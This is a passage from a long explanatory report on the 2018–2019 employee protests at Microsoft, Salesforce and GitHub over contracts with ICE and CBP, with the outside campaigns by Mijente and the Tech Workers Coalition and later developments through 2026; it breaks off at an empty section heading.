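# Mijente, No Tech for ICE and the employee protests at Microsoft, Salesforce and GitHub, 2018–2019

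## The agencies, the organisers and the earlier protests

In June 2018 employees of Microsoft and of Salesforce, which sells business software, asked their companies to end or reconsider contracts with US immigration agencies. Employees of GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary that hosts computer code, made a similar demand in 2019. Outside the companies, Mijente, a network of Latino organisers, pressed the same cause through a campaign called No Tech for ICE, and the Tech Workers Coalition, a volunteer labour group, spread the slogan #TechWontBuildIt among tech workers. The disputed products were mostly ordinary commercial ones, and the argument was about how much responsibility a seller shares for what an agency does with them.

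### ICE and CBP

Microsoft and GitHub sold to US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), while the Salesforce protest concerned US Customs and Border Protection (CBP). Both agencies belong to the Department of Homeland Security, and the same act of Congress created them and gave them separate jobs, according to the R Street Institute's *Understanding Federal Law Enforcement in the United States Part 3*. CBP screens people and goods at airports, seaports and land crossings, and its Border Patrol covers the ground between them. ICE works in the interior. CBP is much larger, with a budget of $16.4 billion around 2018 compared with $7.9 billion for ICE, according to The Conversation.

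Axios' *Why the Minnesota, Portland shootings are not the same* (2026) describes ICE's two main arms. Enforcement and Removal Operations finds, arrests and detains people who have broken immigration law. Homeland Security Investigations pursues drug smuggling, human trafficking and other serious crime. A software licence sold to ICE as a whole may therefore help an investigator on a trafficking case or an officer preparing a deportation, and people outside the agency often cannot tell which.

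The two agencies' roles have since become less distinct. Axios reported in January 2026 that the Border Patrol had also helped ICE with enforcement inside the country during Donald Trump's second term. In 2018 the older division still held, and it mattered because the two agencies played different parts in the policy that set off the protests.

### Family separation in spring 2018

On 6 April 2018 the attorney general, Jeff Sessions, announced a "zero tolerance" policy. Federal prosecutors along the Mexican border were to charge every adult whom Homeland Security referred to them for crossing illegally, even if the offence was a misdemeanour. At first this separated few families, because Homeland Security had long avoided referring parents who crossed with their children. It ended that practice on 4 May, and on 7 May Sessions said publicly that the government would prosecute these parents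 and separate their children from them. The Justice Department's inspector general (DOJ OIG) gives this sequence and found that the attorney general's office was "a driving force" behind the change of 4 May.

Families were separated because parents facing criminal charges went to federal criminal facilities, where children may not stay. The law then treated the children as unaccompanied, and they passed to the Department of Health and Human Services. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration’s “Zero Tolerance” Immigration Enforcement Policy* (2021) describes the role of each enforcement agency. CBP caught the families and referred the parents for prosecution. The US Marshals held the parents until trial. After the criminal case and any sentence, ICE took custody of the parents and began deportation proceedings.

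So CBP was more directly involved in separating families than ICE was. Employees who objected to taking children from their parents had a more direct complaint against a CBP contract, while those who objected to deportation itself had more reason to object to an ICE contract. Many people who were angry in June 2018 conflated the two.

The two official accounts differ in emphasis on whether the government intended the separations. The Congressional Research Service calls them a consequence of prosecuting everyone, not of an explicit separation policy. The DOJ OIG found that Sessions and a small number of other officials understood beforehand that referring parents would separate families, at least for a time, and pressed for the referrals anyway. Both accounts can be correct about the formal policy, but the OIG's finding makes it hard to call the separations accidental.

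On 20 June, Trump (2018) changed course with *Executive Order 13841*, which told Homeland Security to keep families in custody together during their criminal or immigration cases, as far as the law and available funds allowed. The order continued the prosecutions. It also told the attorney general to ask a federal court to relax the Flores settlement on the detention of migrant children, because a 2015 ruling had capped family detention at 20 days. The court refused. CBP meanwhile stopped referring most illegal crossers for prosecution, and another judge ordered the government to reunite the families it had separated.

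The government had by then taken more than 3,000 children from their parents, according to the DOJ OIG. The Congressional Research Service counts 2,816 during the six weeks of the policy, which is the number of children in a class action. It adds 1,556 children separated earlier in the administration and at least 1,000 separated afterwards, for a total of between 5,300 and 5,500. The order stopped the mass separations, but some separations continued. The employee letters at Microsoft and Salesforce were written in the days just before and after the order.

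### Mijente and the Tech Workers Coalition

Mijente opposed deportations well before it took an interest in software. It grew out of #Not1More, an anti-deportation campaign led by Marisa Franco, in 2015. The Women's Media Center describes Franco, an organiser based in Phoenix, as Mijente's co-founder and executive director, and the group as a hub for online and local organising. Tania Unzueta is another co-founder and its political director. She came to Chicago from Mexico City at age ten and took part in civil disobedience by undocumented students in 2010. Jacinta González, who led No Tech for ICE, was Mijente's policy director before moving to MediaJustice, another advocacy organisation.

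The turn to technology came from a puzzle about arrests. Many US cities and counties have "sanctuary" rules, which limit what local police and officials may do for ICE. Mijente's members noticed that ICE was picking people up in such places all the same, and the information behind the arrests seemed to come from the city and county governments themselves. That is the account in Mijente's *The Fight Against Big Tech’s Impact on Deportations*, which goes on to blame technology companies and data brokers for supplying the link. The campaign dates from 2018, the year in which Mijente and its partners published the report *Who's Behind ICE?*

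Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, shows how such a link could arise. The county restricted information sharing with ICE in 2011, but its contract with Appriss, a company that notifies survivors of domestic violence, allowed the company to share data with ICE. Unzueta described the case to members of Congress in July 2026, in testimony published with that of the lawyer Paromita Shah (2026), and said that finding the loophole had taken six years of work. The contract shows that data could bypass the county's rules, but not how many arrests resulted, and Unzueta's testimony gives no number.

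This history explains some of the campaign's priorities. The campaign started by looking at how personal data reached ICE, which led it first to data brokers and to Palantir, whose data-analysis software ICE uses. Mijente's *About* page for the campaign also lists Microsoft and Salesforce among the companies that Mijente holds responsible. The same page lists the campaign's methods, which include organising "with tech workers and students", public education, direct action and demands aimed at particular companies.

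The Tech Workers Coalition organised from within the industry and drew on labour politics. Rachel Melendes and Matt Schaefer founded it in 2014. Melendes had been a contract worker in a technology company's cafeteria and went on to organise for Unite Here, a service workers' union; Schaefer was a software engineer. According to *The Beginnings of TWC (excerpt from Against Tech Oligarchy)* (Tan and Redwine, 2026), they settled on two principles: everyone whose labour keeps the industry going is a tech worker, including cooks and content moderators, and well-paid engineers are workers too, with interests opposed to those of management. The second idea was unusual in the mid-2010s, when most engineers thought of themselves as professionals or future founders.

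The coalition is run by volunteers, has no union-style hierarchy and says it is not a union. Its early work supported other people's unions. In 2017, members who worked as engineers at Facebook helped the company's cafeteria workers organise. They handed out bilingual flyers, brought Unite Here organisers onto the campus as guests and helped workers sign union cards at a nearby Starbucks. The cafeteria workers won their union that July. The engineers gained practical training in organising, which some of them later used in their own campaigns.

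By then the coalition had already protested over immigration enforcement. On 18 January 2017, two days before Trump's first inauguration, it demonstrated outside the Palo Alto headquarters of Palantir, which Peter Thiel, an adviser to Trump, had co-founded. The writer Ben Tarnoff, in *The Making of the Tech Worker Movement*, puts the turnout at about seventy, including employees of Facebook, Google, Intel, Cisco and Stripe. Despite the small turnout, the press covered the protest, as it was unusual for technology workers to picket a technology company. The protesters addressed Palantir's staff more than its executives. Sophie Xie, a former Facebook designer, told a reporter that employees were "one of the most powerful levers" for change inside a company.

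The coalition also gave isolated employees a place to find each other. It had chapters in several cities and a workspace on Slack, a messaging service, which had about 500 users in late 2017 and later drew thousands. JS Tan, who was organising at Microsoft in this period, recalls that the company was so large and compartmentalised that it had few internal channels for political discussion. Tan recalls first meeting other discontented Microsoft employees on the coalition's Slack, and being able to bring them into the organising committee from there. This is first-hand evidence of at least one link between the coalition and the protest inside Microsoft. Tan and Redwine, both long-standing members of the coalition, also say that many of the people in the 2018 campaigns belonged to it, but they give no count.

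### The Never Again pledge and Project Maven

The employees who wrote letters in June 2018 had two recent models. The older was the Never Again pledge, which went online on 13 December 2016, five weeks after Trump's election. During the campaign Trump had spoken of mass deportation and a database of Muslims. In late November a group of technologists met at the San Francisco offices of Stripe, a payments company, to discuss what they could do about it. Leigh Honeywell, then a security manager at Slack, drafted the pledge after the meeting with several co-organisers. The title alluded to Nazi Germany's use of IBM's punch-card machines.

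Signers refused to help build databases that would let the government target people by race, religion or national origin, or "to facilitate mass deportations". They also promised to work within their companies to reduce the collection of data that could serve such targeting, to promote encryption, and to oppose misuse of data they thought illegal or unethical, by means ranging from whistleblowing and destroying data sets to resigning. The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, reports roughly 60 signatures at the launch. A Reuters story the same day, published by Fortune as *Tech Employees Vow Not to Help Trump Surveil and Deport Immigrants* (2016), reported more than 100. The total passed 1,300 within two days and was nearly 3,000 when the organisers closed the list after eight days.

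The ACLU, which later hired Honeywell, called the activism effective because Apple, Google and Uber all said within days that they would not help build a Muslim registry. That promise was easy to make, since none of them was giving up a contract. The pledge also bound signers individually and left each of them to decide when to refuse and what action to take.

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme to use machine learning to analyse drone footage. Google signed a contract to work on it in September 2017 and kept the deal quiet. Some employees found out and objected through official channels, without result, then took the matter to internal mailing lists and forums. In February 2018 an open letter began to circulate asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract. Roughly 4,000 employees signed it, and some resigned. Others compiled research on the project and put awkward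 questions to executives at company meetings. In early June Google announced that it would not renew the contract.

Google let the work run out instead of cancelling it as the letter had demanded, but the employees had won the substance of what they wanted. Tarnoff argues that engineers are expensive to hire and train and can easily find other jobs, so visible discontent frightens management even when nobody stops work. Google's unusually open internal forums also made the discontent easy to organise. Engineers at Microsoft and Salesforce were in the same strong position, but if Tan's memory is accurate, Microsoft had no such open forums. Within a month of Google's announcement, employees at both companies had written similar letters.

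One of the Maven organisers told Tarnoff that the campaign was the Never Again pledge in action, and warned against waiting for an obvious case: "You're not going to get a project titled 'Muslim database.'"

### How ordinary software serves an enforcement agency

Some of what ICE buys is made for policing. Palantir's Investigative Case Management is the core system for Homeland Security Investigations' cases, and its FALCON software maps connections between people, addresses and organisations, according to Tucson Spotlight's *Tech firms’ ICE ties spotlighted by #NoTechForICE campaign*. The products at issue at Microsoft, Salesforce and GitHub were general-purpose ones that a bank or hospital could also buy. A cloud service rents out storage and computing power, which an agency can use for its email or fingerprint records; Homeland Security stores case files, fingerprints and face scans on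 Amazon's. A cloud service may also offer tools such as facial recognition. Customer-management software keeps track of people and an organisation's dealings with them, and can be adapted for recruitment. CBP, which had long struggled to fill its posts, bought Salesforce's cloud services to help it hire, according to Mother Jones' *Tech Employees Are Rallying Against Their Companies’ Work With ICE*. A code repository stores the text of computer programs and records every change, so that several programmers can work on one program without overwriting each other. Its role in enforcement is less direct: it can help an agency's programmers build and repair the systems that officers use to find and arrest people. If the agency runs the repository on its own machines, the seller will not normally see what is in it. The seller of such a product can often truthfully say that it built nothing for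 a particular policy, but its employees can truthfully reply that an agency with better records, more recruits or more reliable software can carry out more of whatever policy it has.

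## What Microsoft and Salesforce employees asked for, and what the companies answered

### The Azure blog post

The Microsoft protest began with a company marketing post that had been online for five months. In *Federal agencies continue to advance capabilities with Azure Government* (2018), a blog post of 24 January, Microsoft announced that ICE had granted an "authority to operate" to Azure Government, its cloud computing service for US public agencies. This security approval cleared the service to hold ICE's most sensitive unclassified data. Microsoft said the agency could use the service to run identity and access systems, process data on devices in the field, and "utilize deep learning capabilities to accelerate facial recognition and identification". It added that it was "proud to support this work".

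Microsoft had added facial recognition to Azure Government in March 2017 as part of Cognitive Services, a set of ready-made AI tools, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft Azure Government now includes facial and emotion recognition feature*.

On Monday 18 June 2018, with family separation dominating the news, social media users came across the post. BuzzFeed News' *Microsoft Removed And Then Replaced A Reference To Working With ICE* reports that the passage about ICE was on the page at 9:50 that morning, was gone by 10:00, and came back after BuzzFeed News asked about it. Microsoft said that an employee had deleted it after seeing the online comments, and called the deletion a mistake. It also conceded that it would have worded the post differently in June. The company confirmed that facial recognition was available to ICE, but said it did not believe the agency was buying or using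 such services for anything related to separating families.

Many employees learned of the ICE contract only that day. Some told Gizmodo that they might leave, and the company would not tell the site whether ICE used particular tools such as Microsoft's facial recognition software, according to an extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft Employees Up in Arms Over Cloud Contract With ICE*.

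### The Microsoft letter

The next day, 19 June, employees posted an open letter to the chief executive, Satya Nadella, on an internal message board. Gizmodo's *Microsoft Employees Pressure Leadership to Cancel ICE Contract* reproduces the text. The signers wrote that they were dismayed to learn of a $19.4 million contract with ICE, and they made three demands:

1. Microsoft should cancel the Azure Government contract with ICE immediately.
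2. It should adopt and publish a rule against serving customers that break international human rights law, and hold its contractors to the same rule.
3. It should commit to transparency and review of its contracts with government agencies, in the US and abroad.

Only the first demand was specific to ICE. The second would have applied to Microsoft's business with every government and required the company to judge which customers were breaking international law. Elsewhere in the letter, the signers also asked Microsoft to drop other clients who "directly enable ICE".

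More than 100 employees had signed by the end of the first day, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft CEO calls border policy ‘cruel and abusive’* (2018). The protest later drew hundreds, but Bloomberg Government's *ICE Seeks Large New Cloud Contract Involving Microsoft, Amazon*, written after October 2019, still gives the early figure of "more than 100".

The value of the business is also less certain than the letter suggests. GeekWire cites a Bloomberg report of more than $19 million in active cloud contracts with ICE, which fits the employees' number. MuckRock's *FOIA*, a public-records request for ICE's Microsoft contracts, quotes an NBC News search of government records that found only a little over $2 million in contracts from ICE and CBP together in 2018. The first figure probably covers the full value of multi-year agreements, and the second only a single year's awards. Both amounts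 were tiny for a company of Microsoft's size.

A few outsiders cut ties with Microsoft. Mat Marquis, a developer and writer, told Gizmodo that he was cancelling his contract with the company, although he had never worked on Azure. Jer Thorp, an artist then in residence at the Library of Congress, pulled out of a talk in a Microsoft conference series in New York. He asked the company to state plainly whether ICE had used its facial recognition tools and whether Microsoft had built any custom AI for the agency.

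### "Mail, calendar, messaging and document management"

Jason Zander, the vice president in charge of Azure, partly answered Thorp's question that evening on an internal message board. He wrote that the work for ICE consisted of moving older mail, calendar, messaging and document management systems to the cloud. "This means we are not doing anything with AI, Cognitive Services, or facial recognition," he added.

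Nadella then sent an email to the whole company, which Axios' *Under fire, Microsoft CEO calls child separation policy "abhorrent"* prints in full. Writing as a parent and an immigrant, he called the separations "cruel and abusive". He repeated Zander's list of services and said that Microsoft was not working with the government on any project related to separating children from their families. He did not promise to end the contract or address the other two demands. Brad Smith, the company's president, published a blog post the same day urging Congress to end the separations if the administration would not.

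The organisers of the letter condemned Nadella's email as inadequate, according to a source quoted in Gizmodo's *Microsoft CEO Downplays ICE Contract in Email to Employees*. One employee complained that Nadella "still doesn't explain why the blog post said facial recognition". The Verge's *Microsoft says it doesn’t work on ICE facial recognition* reports that in July the company said ICE was not using its services for facial recognition, contrary to the blog post, and called for federal regulation of the technology.

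The January post and the June replies are easier to reconcile than the employees thought. The post described what Microsoft's cloud "can" help an agency do once the agency has approved it, while Zander and Nadella described what ICE was doing with it at the time. Cloud customers don't automatically use every tool on offer, so the post is evidence of what Microsoft's cloud could do and how the company was selling it, but only weak evidence of what ICE used. The letter's signers also read more into the post than was there. They quoted Microsoft as boasting that its services "support the core [ICE] agency functions", but in the post ICE's data supported those functions, and Azure was cleared to store the data. However, the denial rested on Microsoft's word alone, and the company had just given two different impressions of the same contract. Both executives also described the "current" work,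 which left Microsoft free to sell ICE more later.

None of this settled the dispute, because the employees' case did not depend on facial recognition. Smith had already said that the company knew of no use of Azure to separate families, and the employees' letter had replied that his statement "does not go far enough". They objected that Microsoft supplied "the technical undergirding" of an agency that was carrying out the policy. Email and document storage fit that description well enough, since an agency with hundreds of offices needs both to move a case from arrest to deportation. The employees' argument was weaker on family separation itself, in which CBP had played the larger part. But Nadella's list did not address objections to ICE's work in general.

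### Salesforce and the border agency

Salesforce's customer, CBP, was the more involved agency. The company announced in early March 2018 that CBP would use its software, and Bloomberg's *Salesforce Staff Ask CEO to Revisit Ties With Border Agency* describes three products. Analytics tools sold as Einstein helped CBP with recruiting. Community Cloud, which organisations use to build online groups for staff or customers, was for personnel matters such as benefits and payroll information. Service Cloud, a system for managing customer and field support, was to handle public feedback and "drive efficiencies" in managing border activities.

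That last phrase worried the employees most. It could have meant anything from answering complaints to coordinating agents, and the company did not clarify it when the protest began. A spokesperson said only that Salesforce was not working with CBP on separating families and was "not aware" of its services being used for that. Microsoft had given almost the same answer a week earlier.

The Salesforce letter began circulating in the week of 18 June and reached the chief executive, Marc Benioff, on Monday 25 June. By then Trump had signed the order against separating families, but the signers wrote that it merely restored the earlier practice of detaining children with their parents, which they also opposed. They asked Benioff to "re-examine" the contractual relationship with CBP and to speak out against the agency's practices. They also wanted a plan for examining how customers used all of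 Salesforce's products and how much harm that use did. Gizmodo's *Salesforce Workers Urge CEO to ‘Re-Examine’ Work With Customs and Border Protection* has the full text.

This request was milder than the one at Microsoft, and milder than what campaigners outside the companies wanted, because Salesforce could re-examine the contract and still keep it. The Nation's *Tell Microsoft and All Other Tech Companies to Break Ties with ICE* called on every technology company to stop doing business with both agencies. The signers at Salesforce also took a different tone, appealing to the company's stated core value of equality and to its "Ohana", a Hawaiian word for family that it uses for its staff and customers. Benioff, the chief executive, was known as a progressive employer, notably for opposing a 2015 Indiana law that critics said would allow discrimination against gay and transgender people.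 That month he had also retweeted criticism of CBP for holding children in "cages". It was reasonable to expect him to be open to persuasion.

More than 650 Salesforce employees, about 2 percent of a workforce of some 30,000, signed the letter to Benioff. Some of them met Tony Prophet, the company's chief equality officer, on the day it was sent.

Benioff refused two days later, in a memo of 27 June reported in Fortune's *Marc Benioff Is ‘Proud’ of Salesforce Employees Protesting Contracts With Border Authorities* (2018). He called the separation of families immoral and said he had paid for legal help for families and written to the White House. But he maintained that the company's software played no part in the policy, and said the work for CBP would continue. On the same day Salesforce pledged $1 million to organisations helping separated families and promised to match employees' donations.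 The Texas legal aid group RAICES later turned down money from the company because of the CBP contract.

The two letters and their answers compare as follows.

| | Microsoft | Salesforce |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | ICE | CBP |
| Product | Azure Government | Service Cloud, Community Cloud, Einstein Analytics |
| Value | $19.4 million, according to the letter | Unknown |
| Signers | More than 100 on the first day | More than 650 after about a week |
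| Main demand | Cancel the contract | Re-examine the contract and speak out against CBP's practices |
| Wider demand | No clients who violate human rights law; review of government contracts | A plan to examine the use of all products |
| Reply | Nadella condemned the separations and kept the contract | Benioff condemned the separations, kept the contract and pledged $1 million |

The Salesforce employees' request was worded more softly and had more signers, but the counts come from different stages of each protest, so they are weak evidence that the wording attracted more support. The softer wording did not get a better answer. Both chief executives agreed with their staff about the government's policy, denied that their products had anything to do with it, and gave up no business.

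### The ethics office

Salesforce did make one lasting change, setting up an office for the ethical and humane use of technology to give the company a regular way of handling such disputes. In an interview with the technology news site Recode, quoted by HSToday, Benioff said people had said untrue things about Salesforce, but the real problem was that "we didn't have a way to have the conversation, and now we do". He predicted that every company would need "a structured conversation around humane use".

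The office did much more to meet the last request in the employees' letter, for a way to examine how customers used the products, than the first, which was about the CBP contract. There is no sign that the office changed that contract, and Benioff defended the sale in the same interview.

A company can forbid certain uses of its software to all customers, or it can refuse certain customers altogether, as the Microsoft letter had asked. Salesforce's leaders made clear that they preferred the first approach some years later, when employees wanted the company to drop the National Rifle Association, the gun lobby. *Salesforce to employees* cites a recording, obtained by the news site Protocol, in which Benioff and the co-chief executive, Bret Taylor, told staff that Salesforce would not bar specific customers.

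That position is defensible because rules about uses treat all customers alike and spare the company from judging elected governments. They also suit a seller whose product does many harmless jobs for the same client. But enforcing them requires somebody to know what the client is doing. They also don't address the objection of employees who think that helping an agency recruit is itself harmful, because recruitment is an ordinary, permitted use.

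### Microsoft and ICE after 2018

Microsoft continued to supply ICE. In another letter in October 2019, this time about GitHub's sale to the agency, Microsoft employees said the company's own technology had been contributing to ICE's work "for years", Fortune (2019) reported. Bloomberg Government then found that ICE was seeking a large new cloud contract involving both Microsoft and Amazon.

The best evidence of what came afterwards is a set of leaked files that The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call obtained and reported on in February 2026. According to Windows Central's (2026) summary of their reporting, ICE's data on Microsoft's servers grew from about 400 terabytes in July 2025 to almost 1,400 terabytes in January 2026. ICE's budget and workforce were also growing fast. Singh (2026) reported for Reuters that the agency appeared to be using Microsoft's office software and AI products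 that search and analyse stored data.

If the reports are right, Zander's 2018 assurance that the work involved no AI no longer holds. But the files do not list the kinds of information ICE stores, so the extra data could be surveillance footage, case files, old email or a mixture. The amount of money involved also can't be worked out from the volume of data.

Microsoft answered in 2026 much as it had in 2018. A spokesperson told Reuters that the company provides "cloud-based productivity and collaboration tools" to ICE and the Department of Homeland Security through partners. The spokesperson said that Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians and that the company did not believe ICE was engaged in it. Microsoft also asked Congress, the executive branch and the courts to set clear legal limits on how police use new technologies.

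Microsoft has enforced such terms against a government at least once, in September 2025, when it disabled some services for an Israeli military unit after early evidence supported press reports of mass surveillance of Palestinians' phone calls. Employees had also protested that work, and Microsoft had fired some of them. The case suggests that Microsoft will act when outsiders produce evidence of a specific forbidden use. The employees of 2018 had no such evidence about ICE, and they were making a different argument.

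The $19.4 million contract may have expired, or ICE may have renewed it or replaced it with purchases through the partners that Microsoft mentions. Microsoft's business relationship with ICE has continued, and ICE's use of Azure has grown.

### Salesforce, ICE and the letter of 2026

Salesforce's contested customer in 2018 was CBP, but by 2025 the company was also seeking contracts with ICE. *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff faces new controversy over ICE contract pitch*, in the Washington Examiner, describes internal documents that the New York Times obtained that October. In a five-page memo of 26 August, Salesforce argued that it was the right company to help ICE "expeditiously" hire 10,000 officers and agents, which would nearly triple the agency's workforce. A spreadsheet listed possible ICE contracts as "opportunities", and a presentation explained how AI could help the agency sort through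 public tips and strengthen its investigations. Salesforce responded that it had also worked with the Obama and Biden administrations.

The recruitment offer resembled what Salesforce had sold to CBP seven years earlier. The tip-line proposal involved the software more directly in enforcement, since a tip can lead to an arrest.

When the documents appeared, Benioff was already facing criticism for suggesting that Trump send the National Guard to San Francisco. Benioff later withdrew the remark and apologized. Employees circulated petitions that month against both the deployment and the company's ties with ICE. In February 2026, at a company event in Las Vegas, Benioff joked to international employees that ICE agents were in the building and watching them. In a message quoted by Salesforce Ben, a news site for users of the software, one employee pointed out that some colleagues were afraid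 to travel for work.

A new letter gathered more than 1,300 signatures and soon passed 1,400, over twice the 2018 total. The signers wrote that they were "deeply troubled" by the reported pitches to ICE, according to HR Brew's *Salesforce employees respond to CEO Marc Benioff’s insensitive ICE comment* (2026), which describes the demand as an end to business with ICE. Semafor's *Corporate leaders face employee pushback over ICE ties* (2026) says more narrowly that the employees wanted Benioff to cancel all potential business. B2B News' *Salesforce staff urge end to ICE deals* (2026) likewise refers to proposed deals and current bids, and adds that the employees asked Benioff to publicly oppose the use of masked agents on US streets. The narrower version fits the documents better, because they concern contracts Salesforce hoped to win. Even on that version, employees were now asking the company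 to refuse work, rather than re-examine it as they had asked before.

Salesforce employees also worried, according to TechTarget's *Salesforce layoffs continue as high-ranking executives leave*, that ICE could use Agentforce, the company's system of AI agents, to automate the handling of tips, in breach of the company's policies on ethical and humane use. The structured conversation that Benioff had promised after 2018 had at least given employees a written standard to cite.

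Employees had less bargaining power this time than in 2018, when technology companies were competing for engineers. Salesforce laid off about 1,000 people in the week the letter circulated, and Semafor called the wider revival of employee activism "slightly more subdued" than in Trump's first term because of the weaker labour market. That makes the doubling of signatures more striking, although the joke probably accounts for some of the increase.

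The company's president, Robin Washington, later told a staff meeting that Benioff had made "a very bad joke" and that the company was listening and "appropriately adjusting", according to Briefly's *Salesforce president says company is 'appropriately adjusting' after Marc Benioff's ICE jokes*. The reported remarks covered the joke and how leaders treat staff, but included no commitment on contracts. It is not publicly known whether ICE accepted any of Salesforce's proposals. The Department of Homeland Security was still an established Salesforce customer in February 2026. It is uncertain whether CBP still uses the three products from 2018, and Salesforce has never announced an end to the contract.

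## How Mijente and the Tech Workers Coalition organised pressure from outside

### The case for a "tech-immigrant alliance"

By late July 2018 both Microsoft and Salesforce had refused their employees' requests. Marisa Franco, Mijente's co-founder, explained why she thought they had refused in a Guardian opinion article on 26 July, *Tech workers must unite to defeat America’s deportation machine*. She argued that rich technology companies can wait out protests and a few bad headlines because the press moves on and government business is worth a great deal to them. By her account, Salesforce, Microsoft, Amazon and Google had all faced similar outside pressure, but only Google had given way, over Project Maven. She attributed this to the size and persistence of its employees' protest. In her view, executives take notice when employees confront them in person, put deadlines at risk and threaten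 to resign.

Franco still saw a use for outside pressure, and credited the result at Google to pressure from both outside and inside the company. She thought it was new for people paid to do the disputed work to side with its opponents. Pipeline workers had not joined the protests against the Dakota Access oil pipeline, nor had prison guards joined those against private prisons. She described the tech workers as part of a "tech-immigrant alliance" and wanted them to "take direction from immigrant rights activists".

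Franco's evidence was a single success, at Google, and that case differed from the others in more than the size of the protest. Google's customer was the Pentagon, and the work had a single military purpose that employees could easily name. Google defended the work partly as a supply of open-source software, much as Microsoft pointed to email and calendars, but that defence was harder to sustain for a drone programme. Google could also let its contract lapse, whereas the Microsoft letter demanded immediate cancellation. Google's employees had been campaigning since February, while those at Microsoft and Salesforce had been campaigning for about five weeks when Franco wrote.

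The numbers fit her argument, though less closely than they first appear to. About 4,000 people signed at Google, compared with more than 650 at Salesforce and, according to Ramirez (2018) in *On the march against tech company complicity*, over 300 at Microsoft. Tarnoff, citing the New York Times, puts Google's full-time staff at 102,000 by March 2019, so roughly 4 percent of them signed. At Salesforce the share was about 2 percent. Doubling the share of signers may have been enough to change the outcome, but it's impossible to tell from one case whether that or some other difference was responsible.

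Google's later record also counts against reading too much into Maven, where staff stopped one project without changing which customers the company would accept. In August 2019, after CBP had invited proposals for cloud services, some Google employees petitioned the company to promise publicly that it would not work for the immigration agencies (De Vynck, 2019, *Google Employees Demand That the Company Avoids Working for U.S. Border Agencies*). By February 2026, more than 900 employees were protesting against Google's contracts with ICE and CBP, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Employees Call on Company to End ICE, CBP Contracts* (2026).

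### The protests of July 2018

Part of the alliance already existed when Franco named it. On 2 July the Tech Workers Coalition held two forums under the slogan #TechWontBuildIt, one at a public library in Redmond, the Seattle suburb where Microsoft is based, and one at the Women's Building in San Francisco. More than 100 people came to the San Francisco forum, which the organiser Ares Geovanos called the group's biggest meeting yet. They talked about their employers for two hours and kept returning to IBM's work for Nazi Germany. Many would speak to reporters only anonymously. KQED's *In a Direct Challenge to Their Employers, Tech Workers Begin to Organize* reported that one man had hired a lawyer after his company threatened to fire him if he talked to the press again.

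The slogan rested on the assumption that a company cannot sell what its engineers refuse to make. This applied better to Maven than to the immigration contracts, because Azure and Service Cloud were already built. Yuvi Panda, a software engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, who attended the forum, described a version of this problem in Broke-Ass Stuart's *Salesforce Employees Join #TechWontBuildIt Fight*. He said that if a drone strike used code he had written four years earlier, he could have done nothing about it. Engineers at Microsoft and Salesforce could refuse to maintain or extend a product, but for most of them that meant refusing to work on something that thousands of other customers also used.

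A week later, on 9 July, protesters gathered outside Salesforce Tower in San Francisco. The San Francisco Progressive Alliance called the rally, and volunteers from the coalition helped organise it. Franco wrote of dozens of people carrying signs, while WNYC's *Tech Workers Demand CEOs Stop Doing Business With ICE, Other U.S. Agencies* describes "a handful". Nobody there identified themselves as a Salesforce employee. Kevin Ortiz, one of the organisers, attributed this to fear of retaliation.

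In their letter to Benioff, the employees had asked him to "re-examine" the CBP contract. The protesters who rallied to support them went further and demanded that he cancel it. Tech Workers Coalition's *Issue 7* (2018), a newsletter sent out before the rally, had already described the letter as a petition "to cancel the company's contract".

At Microsoft the outside groups worked more closely with the staff. Color of Change, a racial justice organisation, gathered more than 300,000 signatures against the ICE contract, and on 26 July its activists and Microsoft employees delivered them to company offices around the country. Employees also presented the petition to Nadella at an internal Q&A, according to Workers World's *Tech workers show growing class consciousness*. This was close to what Franco had in mind, since outsiders gathered the signatures and employees took them to an executive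 whom outsiders could not reach. Microsoft kept the contract. Signing an online petition takes almost no effort, so the signatures gave the company no particular reason to expect that it would lose engineers or customers.

On 31 July Movimiento Cosecha, an immigrants' rights group, held a national day of action against organisations that worked with ICE. Ramirez counts protests in ten cities and 28 arrests. In New York, Cosecha and Science for the People, a left-wing network of scientists and engineers, marched from Microsoft's offices to Salesforce's and then to an Amazon bookshop, where police arrested six people. Ramirez puts the turnout at almost 100, but Science for the People claims "hundreds" by the end, which may include passers-by who joined. Some Microsoft employees leaving work stopped to tell the marchers they agreed with them.

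In Palo Alto that day, dozens of people took a letter to Palantir asking it to cancel its contracts with ICE. BuzzFeed News' *Activists Are Asking Palantir’s CEO To Cancel The Company’s Contract With ICE* prints the letter, whose fourteen signatories include Mijente and the Tech Workers Coalition. The letter is the earliest dated action the two groups are known to have taken together. It urged Palantir's employees to follow the example of those at Salesforce, Microsoft and Amazon. No Palantir employees joined the protest, and when staff would not open the door, the protesters taped the letter to it.

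At the end of August, Mijente took the same message to Burning Man, an arts festival in the Nevada desert popular with technology workers. It put up a tall wooden cage and gave visitors free ice and fans with the words "Who's Behind ICE?" and the faces of Alex Karp and Jeff Bezos, the heads of Palantir and Amazon. Franco also writes in *We Went to Burning Man to Tell Tech* that Microsoft and Salesforce kept ICE running "in other ways", with email and customer support software.

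### RAICES and Salesforce's customers

Salesforce offered RAICES, a Texas legal aid group, $250,000 of the $1 million it had pledged in June. On 19 July the group's executive director, Jonathan Ryan, refused the money unless Salesforce ended its contract with CBP. In a letter quoted in The Hill's *Immigrant rights group rejects $250k donation from company with Border Patrol contract*, he accused the company of trying to "buy your way out of ethical responsibility".

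Ryan told KQED that Salesforce's software was CBP's "operational backbone" and therefore directly supported its policies. That was a strong claim, given what CBP was known to have bought. The refusal did more damage than the argument, because Benioff had presented the donations as evidence of Salesforce's values, and now one of the best-known groups defending separated families would not accept them. RAICES could afford to turn the money down because it had raised tens of millions of dollars that summer.

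At least six other organisations threatened to cut ties with Salesforce, according to *Salesforce Faces Boycott Threat as RAICES Rejects $250,000 Donation Over CBP Contract* (Cameron and Menegus, 2018). Some vendors declined to take part in Dreamforce, the company's annual conference, the Tech Workers Coalition wrote in *Issue 10*. During the conference in September, activists projected #CancelTheContract while Metallica played on the main stage. Benioff emailed to pull out of a planned conversation with Ryan, explaining that he was scuba diving. As the protests were ending, Salesforce executives made a small concession by agreeing to a meeting about the CBP contract. This account comes from the coalition's own newsletter, *Issue 19* (2018), which is hardly neutral.

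Franco's argument had not covered pressure from customers. A company that sells software to other organisations has to worry about losing customers as well as engineers, and a customer can leave without risking anyone's job. It is not known how many of the six carried out their threat.

### *Who's Behind ICE?*

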